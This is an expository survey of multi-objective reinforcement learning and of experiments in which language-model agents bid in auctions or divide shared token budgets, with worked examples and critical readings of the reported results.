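Pareto Q-learning also learned faster. It settled after about 60,000 steps, against 150,000 for the other two, which had to repeat their training for every set of weights. Shah and Jeewa couldn't use it in Four-Room, however, because it stores its estimates in a table with an entry for every action in every situation, and Four-Room would need too many entries. There the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49. Shah and Jeewa's results table lists 12 solutions for the weighted sum and 9 for Chebyshev, while their text gives 14 and 11. Finding these solutions took 64 runs of 800,000 steps for each rule.

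The two low scores in Deep Sea Treasure have different causes. The front bends inwards, so the weighted sum found only its two ends, the nearest treasure and the largest one. A better learner using the same weighted sum would have found nothing more. For example, one treasure between them has a value of 13.71 and a time penalty of 8.33. The nearest treasure scores higher than this one whenever value has less than 37% of the weight, and the largest scores higher whenever value has more than 6%, so at least one of them beats it at every weighting.

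The Chebyshev rule can select any efficient solution if it has the right weights, so the limits of a weighted sum don't explain the solutions it missed. Eleven sets of weights may have been too few, but Shah and Jeewa also saw the algorithm find solutions during training and lose them again. Q-learning adds the next reward to the estimated value of everything after it. A weighted sum can be split up this way, but a largest shortfall can't, because which objective is furthest behind depends on the rewards already collected.

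When the weighted sum isn't the cause of poor results, a better learner can help a lot. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024, *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*) trained a single neural network that takes the weights as an input, so one training run covers every weighting. On their version of Deep Sea Treasure, the network covered the whole front, apart from some stray results at weights that almost ignore fuel. The method still relies on weighted sums, so it can work only where the front doesn't bend inwards. Terekhov and Gulcehre add that researchers mostly test multi-objective methods on toy problems, while developers already use single-reward learning for language models, walking robots and scientific equipment.

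### The average outcome and the single outcome

A utility function that isn't a weighted sum raises a question of timing. Suppose an agent works for two users and finishes *a* tasks for one and *b* for the other, with utility √*a* + √*b*, which favours balanced results. Under the first plan, it tosses a coin and finishes 100 tasks for the winner and none for the loser. Under the second, it finishes 36 for each. The developer can calculate the utility in two ways:

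utility of the average outcome = *u*(E[**v**])
average utility of the outcomes = E[*u*(**v**)]

where E stands for the average over chance.

| Plan | Utility of the average outcome | Average utility of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for 100 tasks | √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 | 10 |
| 36 tasks for each user | 12 | 12 |

The first calculation favours the coin toss and suits users who come back every day and care about their monthly totals. The second favours the equal split and suits users with a single deadline. With a weighted sum, the two calculations always agree.

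The distinction also determines whether one reward is enough. If the goal is to maximize the average utility, the developer can give the agent a reward of √*a* + √*b* at the end of each run, provided the agent can remember its totals so far. The utility of the average outcome breaks the independence axiom, because both results of the coin toss have a utility of 10 but the toss itself has a utility of 14.1. No single reward for each result can reproduce this difference, so the agent has to track its expected results for the two users separately.

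Vamplew and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that giving the agent the utility as a reward after every step would be a mistake in either case. An agent that finishes one task for the same user in each of ten steps would receive a total of 10 instead of √10 (about 3.2), so it would have no reason to balance its work between the two users.

In Deep Sea Treasure, the eight solutions that the weighted sum missed are worth having only if each dive is judged separately, rather than by the average over many dives. A submarine that tosses a coin before each dive to choose between the nearest treasure and the largest gets an average value of about 9.8 at an average time cost of 4.8. That is better on both counts than the one treasure that Pareto Q-learning failed to find, which has a value of 6.78 and a time cost of 7.46. For each of the eight, some lottery of this kind does better on average.

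### Several agents with several rewards each

*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to games in which each agent receives several rewards and may randomise its actions. In a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, no agent can improve one of its objectives without making another worse, as long as the others keep to their strategies. Lin and colleagues prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium, and that these equilibria are exactly the ordinary Nash equilibria of the games in which each agent maximises some positively weighted sum of its rewards.

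Weighted sums therefore cover every stable outcome of this kind. Vamplew and colleagues had argued in 2021 that games with several objectives are fundamentally different from games with one, because they may have no Nash equilibrium. A game can lack an equilibrium when agents maximise a non-linear utility of their average outcome, but not when they maximise positive weighted sums.

The choice of objectives and weights still matters a great deal. MOMAland, a collection of more than ten test environments for agents with several objectives, includes a traffic experiment in which 4,200 drivers each learn separately which of three routes to take. The two objectives are travel time and a toll based on the delay that each driver causes. When all the weight is on time, every driver takes the route through a shortcut, and the average trip takes 18 units of time. When at least half the weight is on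 the toll, the drivers split between the other two routes, and the average falls to 15. In both cases each driver compares routes by one weighted number, so the improvement comes from including the harm to others in that number.

In MOMAland's beach environment, 50 agents choose among five sections of beach that each have room for three. Felten and colleagues found that the agents did better when each received the reward for the whole beach rather than for its own section. Even so, they scored higher during early random exploration than after learning, because they couldn't keep the good arrangements they had found by chance. The agents weighted crowding and variety equally throughout, so their difficulty was in coordinating with one another.

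Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, studied a shared pot of money. In the two-player version, each player has 4 coins and either invests them all or keeps them. The game multiplies the pot by a factor *f* and splits it equally. With *f* = 1.5, a player receives the following rewards, with its share of the pot first and the coins it kept second:

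| | The other invests | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | (6, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Keep | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |

The player's utility is its share of the pot, raised to the power *β*, plus the coins it kept. With *β* = 1, keeping the coins is always better, by 7 to 6 if the other player invests and by 4 to 3 if not. With *β* = 2, investing is always better, by 36 to 13 if the other player invests and by 9 to 4 if not. With *β* = 0.5, keeping them is better by a wide margin.

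Orzan and colleagues trained 20 agents, four at a time, with values of *f* between 0.5 and 6.5. At *β* = 0.5, the agents moved strongly towards keeping their coins in every game, including those where investing would have earned each of them more. At *β* = 2 and above, they invested far more often than at *β* = 1. More investment can leave agents with fewer coins. In the two-player game with *f* = 0.5, two investors end up with 2 coins each instead of 4, yet at *β* = 3 investing is the best reply to an investor, with a utility of 8 compared with 5 for keeping. Because all the agents learned from the list, the experiment shows how the shape of the utility affects their choices, but not whether the list was better than a single reward.

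The 2025 experiments by Lin and colleagues come closer to testing the list itself. In one environment, Resource Race, two agents compete for a red source near their starting point and blue sources in a far corner. The weights on red and blue are unknown during training, so the agents first explore wherever their estimates are most uncertain. The algorithm then uses the same data to compute an equilibrium for each weighting requested later.

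Lin and colleagues compared this method with four others in four environments, using ten training runs and 60 random weightings per run. It had the highest average utility in every environment, and its agents had the least to gain by changing strategy on their own. One alternative trained on a single reward with equal weights, which gave its agents little incentive to learn about outcomes that matter only under other weights. Keeping the rewards separate was not enough by itself, since a version that did so but explored at random also did worse.

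The method's guaranteed amount of exploration rises with the number of possible joint actions, which is 25 for two agents with five actions each and nearly 10 million for ten such agents. During exploration, someone must also choose all the agents' actions together, which is difficult if the agents have different owners.

### A separate learner for each need

A designer can also give each objective its own learner inside a single agent. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested this with an agent that must keep four internal levels near a target of 5, as an animal does with food and water. Each level falls a little with every step and rises when the agent is near the matching resource. The four resources are in different corners of a grid, so the agent has to divide its time among them, and while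 it restores one level, the other three keep falling.

Dulberg and colleagues compared two agents, each with about 1.09 million parameters in total. The first had one network and one reward, based on a combined measure of all four gaps between level and target. The second had four smaller networks, each rewarded only for its own level. To choose an action, the second agent added the scores its four networks gave each option and took the highest total. It therefore also had one number for each action, but it learned about each need separately.

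The single network did better the longer it spent on random actions at the start of training, up to 10,000 steps. With almost no deliberate exploration, the four networks did at least as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that whenever one network determines the action, the other three are exposed to places they would not have chosen. Halfway through training, they fixed one level at 20, far outside the range the agents had experienced. The single network then lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the four networks kept them steady. In a follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), they suggest that similar pressures may explain why people have long described themselves as made up of several selves.

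The 2022 comparison wasn't quite between a sum and its parts. If *d* is the gap between a level and its target, each small network worked to reduce *d*², but the single network worked to reduce

√(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + *d*₃⁴ + *d*₄⁴)

This formula gives very little reward for closing a small gap while a large one remains. With one gap of 4 and another of 1, the single network receives a reward of about 0.03 for closing the smaller gap, while the small network responsible for that gap receives 1. If a level fixed at 20, which is 15 away from its target, stayed in the formula, closing a gap of 1 in another level gave the single network only about 0.002. The single network's difficulty after the disturbance may therefore be due in large part to the formula, and a plain sum of the four squared gaps would have been a fairer comparison. Dulberg and colleagues did favour the single network in one respect,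 by tuning the discount factor for it and then using the same value for both designs.

Later tests of divided agents have had mixed results. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, a 2025 benchmark based on a multi-stage industrial process, compares specialised agents with one central agent. The specialised agents learned better at first, but the central agent performed about as well once the researchers removed unsuitable actions from its options. In that benchmark, a simple hand-written rule remained the strongest competitor in every setting. In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026), a controller with specialised modules and a learned way of choosing between them beat a centralised network on average. The task involved escaping a predator, so the most urgent objective kept changing. The averages covered only three and six training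 runs.

These experiments can show what an agent can learn from a given signal and how much training it needs. They can't establish that a deployed agent needs several rewards, because that also depends on whether its weights will change and whether a simple rule would be enough. They also provide little evidence yet about systems with many stakeholders. Vamplew and colleagues reported in 2024 that most research covers only two to four objectives, and that most existing algorithms are efficient only for small numbers of them. Giving every user of a shared system a separate objective could require hundreds.

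## Experiments in which language-model agents bid one number for the right to act

A reward at the end of a task doesn't show which agents earned it. If a planner, a researcher and a writer produce a good report together, each needs a signal of what its own part was worth. The agents can get this signal by buying the unfinished work from one another. Each agent makes a single bid, and the price it gets for its work replaces a reward from the designer.

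### A chain of payments

At each step, the eligible agents bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, does its part, and sells the result to the next winner. The first agent pays the system, and the last collects the reward for the finished task.

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 credits, and a planner, an executor and a verifier win the three auctions with bids of 2, 5 and 8:

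| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the system | 5 from the executor | 3 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 8 from the verifier | 3 |
| Verifier | 8 to the executor | 10 as the reward | 2 |

The executor only had to judge what it could get for its work if it started from this plan, so nobody had to calculate how much the plan contributed to the answer.

If the plans get worse and the task succeeds only half the time, the verifier still pays 8 but collects 5 on average, so it loses 3 per task. When its money runs out, a verifier that bids 4 takes over. The executor then pays 5 for a plan and sells its work for 4, until it also goes bankrupt and an executor that bids 3 replaces it. The planner's income falls from 5 to 3 only after this second replacement. It can fall sooner if agents adjust their bids.

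*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces this scheme to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s, in which simple condition-action rules bid to post messages on a shared board. Eric Baum later added strict property rights in a system he named after Hayek. In 2020 Chang and colleagues proved that if the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best policy for the whole task is an equilibrium among agents that each optimize only their current transaction. However, the full price reaches the seller without a subsidy only if every agent has an exact copy to bid against.

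The bid is a single-value signal, but the buyer also receives the work itself, which may be pages of text. The price determines who acts and who gets paid, and the agents communicate the details of the task separately.

### A population that goes bankrupt and reproduces

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built such a market from language-model agents. All the agents in a population run on the same fixed model and differ in their prompts. One part of the prompt tells the agent when to try to act, and another tells it what to do. Agents also pay rent from time to time. The system deletes agents that run out of money, copies the richest with small changes to their prompts, and creates corrected versions of agents that failed.

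When a new agent first becomes eligible, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing one, so the newcomer is certain to win once. The bid then never changes, so an executor pays the same for a good plan as for a bad one, unless its prompt tells it not to act on bad plans. Qi and colleagues also tried bids written by the language model, equal bids for all agents, and bids in proportion to wealth, but the fixed bids worked best.

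Bankruptcy turns these arbitrary numbers into prices. Suppose the best agent can earn 8 credits from a situation, the highest bid so far is 5, and newcomers bid up to 0.5 more. A capable newcomer that bids 5.5 makes a profit and survives, and later ones enter at 6 and 6.5. An agent that bids more than 8 loses money and eventually goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up between 7.5 and 8, provided that the situation keeps recurring, its payoffs stay stable and capable newcomers keep arriving. The proof describes the long run, but one of their populations trained on only 30 tasks.

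They tested the system in five areas. In mathematics, planners, executors and verifiers with very short outputs solved competition problems from a set called MATH. In financial research, each agent could use only one of four tools. The other tasks were open-ended science questions, the mapping of neural-network computations onto a chip, and a program for moving data cheaply between cloud providers. The main comparisons were with "complete" agents, which had access to the whole task:

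| Task | Market, mean | Market, best | Complete agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B (accuracy) | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Financial research (accuracy) | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% to 50.0% |
| Science questions (accuracy) | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean, 5.0% best |
| Chip mapping (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | – | 43.1 |
| Data transfer (cost, lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930 |

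The best-known result is that training raised the MATH score of a population of weak agents from 15.9% to 57.0%, above the complete agent's 51.9%. The main results table gives the 57.0 with a spread of 3.36, as if it were an average, but the table of ablations (tests with one part of the system changed or removed) lists 57.0 as the best run and 43.9 as the mean. If the ablation table is right, the market still gained 28 points on average, but its average score was eight points below the complete agent's. Someone who trains several populations can keep the best one, but would have to choose it using problems outside the test. With a second small model, Gemma-2-9B, the reported margin over the complete agent was only 0.8 points.

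The financial result has a similar problem. Qi and colleagues report a rise from 45% to 60% over one training run, compared with 50% for a debate among several agents. But the mean in the ablation table is 52.5%, and there are only 20 test questions, so the average advantage over debate is half a question.

The financial ablations also separate the bidding from the rest of the system:

| Version | Mean accuracy |
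|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% |
| Without copying rich agents | 33.5% |
| Without correcting failed agents | 26.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, much less than removing either way of producing new agents. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from improving the prompts, with wealth determining which prompts to keep. In another test, an agent with all four tools joined the specialists but did not take over. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to one copy.

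These experiments do not show that a market is the best use of a given amount of computing. John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, that the populations contained 10 to 17 agents. In August 2026, the researchers were still planning to compare a market, at equal computing budgets, with a stronger model and with a single model given more time to reason.

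### Copies, lone bidders and rivals

A market whose agents belong to different owners must also give those owners a reason to take part. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that exact copies remove that reason. If two identical agents value a draft at 8, both bid 8, and the winner pays 8 and gains nothing. No owner would choose to create such a copy, because it would compete with the original.

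A lone bidder causes the opposite problem. The three auction rules that Gemp and colleagues tested handle it differently. In the table below, the first case has fixed bids of 8 and 6, and the second has a single agent that values the draft at 8:

| Rule | Two bids: buyer pays, seller gets | Lone bidder: buyer pays, seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 8, 8 | almost 0, almost 0 |
| Second-price (Vickrey) | 6, 8 | 0, 8 |
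| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |

Under the second-price rule, the platform has to make up the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller gets. Under the other two rules, a lone buyer gets the draft for almost nothing, so the agent that wrote it can't cover its costs and leaves. The agent before it in the chain then has one fewer buyer, and the failure spreads backward.

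Gemp and colleagues reproduced this collapse in a simulated translation market. Translating French directly into English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. With one agent for each language pair, the first-price and credit-conserving markets failed, and the second-price market needed subsidies of up to $0.88 at a single step. When each pair had several agents with slightly different costs, the market produced a $0.04 route from French to Korean through Spanish and English. Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule for their later experiments because it needs no subsidy and passes the whole winning bid to the seller.

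A first-price bidder has to bid less than its valuation to make a profit. Each agent in these experiments uses a small neural network to estimate what the work is worth to it, and multiplies this by a factor between 0 and 1. With a value of 8 and a factor of 0.75, it bids 6 and earns 2 if it wins. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the factor:

- Mirror descent lowers it after a win and raises it after a loss.
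- Thompson sampling draws a random guess at the lowest bid that would win. Even when its estimate is centred on the right value, half the guesses are too low.
- The Bayes-optimal method picks the factor with the highest expected profit under its current beliefs, which can stop it from trying the bids that would correct those beliefs.
- PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, compares each profit with a running average. When competition gets tougher, even a successful higher bid earns less than that average, so the method learns to bid too little.

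With two agents per language pair, only mirror descent and PPO kept the translation market going, but all four methods worked with four agents per pair.

The next tests used language models. In News Market, agents buy evidence about invented company scandals from four kinds of publisher, and a sales agent writes the answer. In HotpotQA, the answer depends on two of ten paragraphs. The comparison was with a central controller that chooses every step itself:

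| System | News Market | Cost per task | HotpotQA | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central, cheap model | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Market, same cheap model | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |
| Central, stronger model | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |

The market was clearly worthwhile in News Market, where it scored 25 points higher than the same model under central control and cost about a tenth as much as the stronger model. In HotpotQA it cost about eight times as much as central control with the cheap model and was no more accurate. These figures are for mirror descent. With PPO, the market's accuracy was 40% and 58%, respectively.

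The markets were also less decentralised than they look. A central model, the assessor, reads the task so far and scores every agent from 0 to 10, and the agents base their bids on that score. In HotpotQA, the assessor accounted for about 94% of the market's cost. In News Market, its prompt contains rules about the order of work, such as giving the sales agent 0 or 1 while important facts are missing, so part of the coordination came from human-written instructions. The central controller had no such assessor.

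A third test, on difficult mathematics problems, used bids to decide when to stop. At each stage, an agent that would submit the current answer bid against agents that would check or improve it. The auction reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a central model that chose between "finish" and "refine". Both used about the same number of refinements. The auction used valuations learned from training problems, while the central model worked only from a prompt, so training may explain some of the difference.

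First-price bidding can also pick the wrong agent. If an agent that values a task at 10 bids 6, and one that values it at 8 bids 7, the second wins and the system loses 2 in value. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies how large this loss can get when agents bid for a single prompt. In equilibrium, the auction achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. If two agents always value the prompt at half the average best value or more, the guarantee rises to 82%. If agents instead reach 90% of that average only nine times out of ten, two of them leave the guarantee at 63%, four raise it to 74% and sixteen to 84%. In the paper's simulated auctions, which were based on real model results, losses were often much smaller than these guarantees allow.

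### Paying to speak

Agents can also bid for a turn in a conversation. In the Dynamic Auction-based Language Agent, or DALA, which Fan, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Cost-Effective Communication*, each agent drafts a message and a trained network estimates its value to the team. The system rescales the values so that an average message scores zero, and then sets

bid = value of the message ÷ number of tokens

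with zero as the lowest bid. The auction accepts the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits the round's token budget. Depending on its bid, an agent sends the full message, a summary or a few keywords, or stays silent.

DALA was slightly more accurate than the best earlier method, AgentPrune-R, which removes some of the links between agents, and it used fewer tokens:

| Method | MMLU accuracy | MMLU tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
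|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALA | 84.3% | 0.38 million | 96.2% | 6.2 million |
| AgentPrune-R | 84.0% | 0.96 million | 95.8% | 7.5 million |
| Debate | 83.7% | 1.5 million | 90.2% | 22 million |
| One agent | 82.1% | 0.15 million | 85.4% | 3.5 million |

MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The study's text gives DALA's token use on MMLU as 0.18 million instead of 0.38 million, and the average in its ablation table fits the lower figure. With either figure, DALA uses far fewer tokens than AgentPrune-R on MMLU. On GSM8K it uses about 17% fewer. All the agents ran on a GPT-4 model from 2023.

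With a budget of 100,000 tokens for all of MMLU, agents stayed silent in 33% to 40% of cases, depending on the subject. With a million tokens, they stayed silent in 3% to 6%.

When Fan and colleagues let agents bid the value alone, without dividing by length, accuracy fell by five to six points and token use rose by half. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what a bid should contain, but it only compares two kinds of single-number bid. All five reduced versions of DALA also scored below the single agent on MMLU, although debate without an auction scored above it. The losses may therefore reflect both the missing part's contribution and disruption to other parts that depended on it.

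DALA's formula also counts length twice, once in the bid and once in the budget. Suppose 100 tokens are available, and the auction must choose between a 100-token message with a value of 10 and a 10-token message with a value of 2. Their bids are 0.1 and 0.2, so the auction accepts the short message and leaves 90 tokens unused, though the long message has five times the value. An auctioneer that received value and length as separate numbers could choose the long one.

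### Facts that a single bid hides

A bid in money can hide a similar difference. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, calculate the lowest payment at which an agent breaks even if it gets paid only for success and owes a penalty for failure:

bid = (cost + penalty × chance of failure) ÷ chance of success

With a $2 penalty for failure, an agent that costs 8 cents and succeeds 80% of the time bids 60 cents, and so does an agent that costs 34 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. A buyer who gains $10 from a success should prefer the second agent, but can't tell them apart by their bids.

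More numbers help only if they are accurate, and the models in this study predicted their own performance poorly. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to predict their results on 93 software repairs. On average, Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted a 92.9% chance of success and GPT-5.2 predicted 63.2%, but each succeeded on 80.6% of the repairs. Gemini expected to use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000. Reminding the models of past results improved their predictions but hardly changed the profits in simulated auctions.

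The study also compared bidding with a central router that used the same six models. The router solved 27 of 50 tasks and the market 23, but an earlier run of the same market solved 29, so neither is clearly better. Each agent in this market reported a chance of success and an expected time as well as a price. The operator combined the price and the chance of success with its own cost estimate into one score, and used the expected time only to break ties.

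Other systems also collect several pieces of information and then reduce them to one number. *Agora* (2026) combines an agent's confidence with a weighted sum of money and delay into one bid. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents bid with written plans, and the system picks the plan with the lowest cost minus value. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes each provider by its cost and chance of success. The bids in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) contain a price and the levels of three attributes.

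No published experiment seems to have directly compared single-number bids with bids of several numbers, using the same language-model agents and the same tasks. The experiments with Economy of Minds, the sequential auctions, DALA and MarketBench mostly compare a market with central control, debate or a single agent. They show that agents can sometimes coordinate well with single-number bids, but not whether they would do better with bids of several numbers.

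Fradkin and Krishnan expect that bids with more than one number would help, at least when more computing raises the chance of success. In one of their tests, GPT-5.2 solved 24 tasks using 4.4 million tokens, and 35 using 321 million tokens in a different setup with twice the time limit. They call a single bid with one expected cost "the wrong object" for such cases. An agent could instead offer a schedule, such as a 50% chance of success for 20,000 tokens or an 80% chance for a million, and the buyer could choose. They did not test this, and they think agents first need to get better at predicting a single chance of success.

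### Separate prices for separate goods

When agents trade an entire unfinished task, one price covers everything in it. If a report has excellent data and a poor summary, the price doesn't show which part the buyer valued. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this a "deep" market and propose a "wide" one, which divides the task into goods with separate prices. An agent buys and changes only the goods it can use, so many agents can work at once, and none has to value the whole task.

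In a wide market, each agent submits its value for every bundle of goods. A central procedure then computes an allocation and prices that support it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume such a procedure exists but note that the computation is often intractable.

They also show how prices would travel backwards through a chain of producers. Suppose reports sell for 10 credits, and one more search result lets a writing agent produce half a report more. The writing agent can then pay up to 5 credits for a search result. If a search agent gets three results from each query, it can pay 10 × 0.5 × 3 = 15 credits for a query. In general, when an agent turns inputs *x* into outputs *f*(*x*), the most it can pay for a little more of input *i* is

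*p*ᵢ = *q*₁ × ∂*f*₁/∂*x*ᵢ + *q*₂ × ∂*f*₂/∂*x*ᵢ + …

where *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the prices of its outputs, and each ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ is the extra output per extra unit of that input. This is the chain rule of calculus, and backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, uses it in the same way. The goods' shadow prices are therefore gradients, the same kind of rates of change that backpropagation computes.

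The formula requires output to vary smoothly with inputs. Half a report may be worth nothing, and a search agent can't run a tenth of a query, so the gradient can be misleading or undefined for the kind of work that language-model agents do. The formula also assumes that who supplies whom is already settled, and an agent can use it only if it can predict the prices of its outputs.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh reported no experiment and wrote that it "remains to be seen" how to fit standard learning problems into a wide market. Nobody seems to have published a test with language-model agents since. Gemp and colleagues still auction one unfinished task to one agent at a time, and they list the lack of parallel work as a limitation.

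## Experiments in which language-model agents and tasks share a budget

Auctions for the right to act determine which agent works next. Often, though, the tasks are already fixed and share one pool of tokens, money or machine capacity, so whatever one task uses is unavailable to the others. In the simplest case, one model gets several problems and one budget, and divides the budget among them itself, without prices or bids.

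### Six problems and one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on contests of six problems, with three easy, two medium and one hard. The problems covered mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. In one setting, the model could only write, and the budget limited its output tokens. In the other, it could also use tools, and the budget limited the number of computing actions. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit.

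To find out what each model could have achieved, Wang and colleagues ran every problem on its own at five budget levels, five times per level. The success rates at the five levels form the problem's response curve. A program then went through all 46,656 ways of giving each of the six problems one of these levels or nothing, and picked the plan with the most expected correct answers that fitted the budget. Averaged over the six main models and the three subjects, the scores out of six were:

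| Budget | Model's own allocation | Best plan from the response curves |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, 20% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Tokens, 80% | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Tool actions, 20% | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Tool actions, 80% | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The best plan scored higher in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, setting and budget, and tied in the other. No real scheduler could follow this plan, because it requires knowing beforehand which problems the model can solve. The plan also picks the highest of several success rates, each estimated from only five runs, so luck inflates its score a little. A good scheduler would probably recover less than the full gap of about one answer per contest.

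Equal shares are a more modest standard. Wang and colleagues counted the problems that a model had solved on its own with no more than a sixth of the contest budget. With the 80% budget and no tools, this count exceeded the number solved under the model's own allocation for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, but for four according to its results section (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8). The count favors equal shares because a problem counts as solved if just one of 25 attempts succeeded. With the 20% budget, equal shares can be too small to be useful, as GPT-5.5 would have had six tokens for each abstract-reasoning problem.

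Human annotators looked at why models with tools missed problems that the best plan would have allocated budget to. With the tight budget, the usual reason was that the model had spent it on other problems, which explained 42% of such misses for GLM-5.2, 59% for Claude Opus 4.8, 66% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Hy-3. With the looser budget, the most common reason for four of the six models was stopping too early. They opened a problem they had solved in isolation, made some progress and gave up, though the budget was enough to finish it.

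Models without tools also tended to use more of the budget on whichever problem came first. The problems were in random order, yet accuracy was lower on the last problem than on the first for every model and budget. With the tight budget, the models used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, compared with 17% under an equal split.

Wang and colleagues then tried requiring three models, with tools and the tight budget, to take one paid step on every problem before taking a second on any. Programming scores rose for all three models, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's going from 2.60 to 4.10, probably because compiling and testing a program quickly shows whether more work will help. But Hy-3's abstract-reasoning score fell from 1.22 to 0.48.

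### Models that ask for the wrong amount

In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) made models commit to dividing a token budget among problems before starting. They tested twenty models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model received pools of about 30 problems and half the tokens it had needed to attempt them all. It had to list the problems it would try, in order, and the number of tokens it would allot to each.

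Al Nazi and Roy Dipta scored every plan twice, once treating its token amounts as advisory and once as binding. With advisory amounts, each problem used as many tokens as the model had previously spent on it, so only the choice and order of problems mattered. With binding amounts, a problem given too few tokens earned nothing and still used up its allocation. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the best choice with full knowledge, the average score was 0.10 with advisory amounts and −0.60 with binding ones.

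Here a scheduler did better by ignoring the token amounts, even though a list of amounts contains more information than a ranking. The problem was the amounts themselves. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept a plan's problems and order but gave each problem an equal share, they recovered 57% of the difference between the two scores. Giving each problem its measured token use plus a fifth recovered 89%. The binding score is harsh because it gives no credit for a problem whose amount is even one token too small, though a model that knew its limit might have written less. The random order also never had to commit to amounts.

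Both studies show that models judge their own needs badly, so a scheme that relies on those judgments will inherit the errors, whatever form the messages take. Neither study shows whether agents should send one number or several.

### From response curves to one price

A program can do the dividing if it knows roughly what each task gains from more budget. Suppose a report has three subtasks, and each further 1,000 tokens adds this many points of quality:

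| Subtask | First 1,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 24 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Draft | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Review | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

The budget is 6,000 tokens. The program tries different prices, in points per 1,000 tokens, and each subtask buys every block of 1,000 tokens that adds more points than the price. The subtasks buy a total of 4,000 tokens at a price of 22 and 7,000 at a price of 12. At 18 they buy exactly 6,000, with 1,000 going to the plan, 2,000 to the draft and 3,000 to the review. This allocation earns 159 points, compared with 145 for equal shares.

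Each subtask reports a whole curve, here four numbers, and receives a single price. It can calculate its share from that price without the other curves. One price is enough because tokens are the only scarce resource.

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, apply this method to the phases of a multiagent pipeline. They assume that the quality a phase contributes with a budget of *x* dollars is

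*a*(1 − e^(−*bx*))

where *a* is the highest quality the phase can reach and *b* is how quickly it gets there. One language model, the controller, estimates *a* and the numbers of tokens that would bring the phase to about 50% and 90% of its potential. A program calculates *b* from these and solves a knapsack problem, which means filling a limited budget with the most valuable contents. At a price *λ* per dollar of budget, a phase should get

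*x* = (1/*b*) ln(*ab*/*λ*)

or nothing if *ab* is below *λ*. The program adjusts *λ* until the phases together use the whole budget. A second version multiplies the phases' qualities, because one failed phase can ruin the whole task. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this version also needs only one price.

The main test used 150 programming tasks and four phases: planning, splitting up the task, writing the code and refining it. With half the money the pipeline normally spent, the multiplying version kept 94.4% of the normal quality, compared with 88.1% when the controller divided the budget directly. The difference came from the medium and hard tasks, since the two methods did about equally well on easy ones.

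To separate the effect of the curves from that of the division, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested a variation in which the controller received the fitted curves but divided the money itself. The average score fell by about four points out of 100, to slightly below that of the controller without curves. The solver, however, did well even with rough curves. Independent random errors of 50% in *a* and *b* lowered the score by only 1.4 points. This fits the results from TRIAGE. There, an amount slightly below the true cost earned nothing, whereas a slightly wrong curve here only moves a little money from one phase to another.

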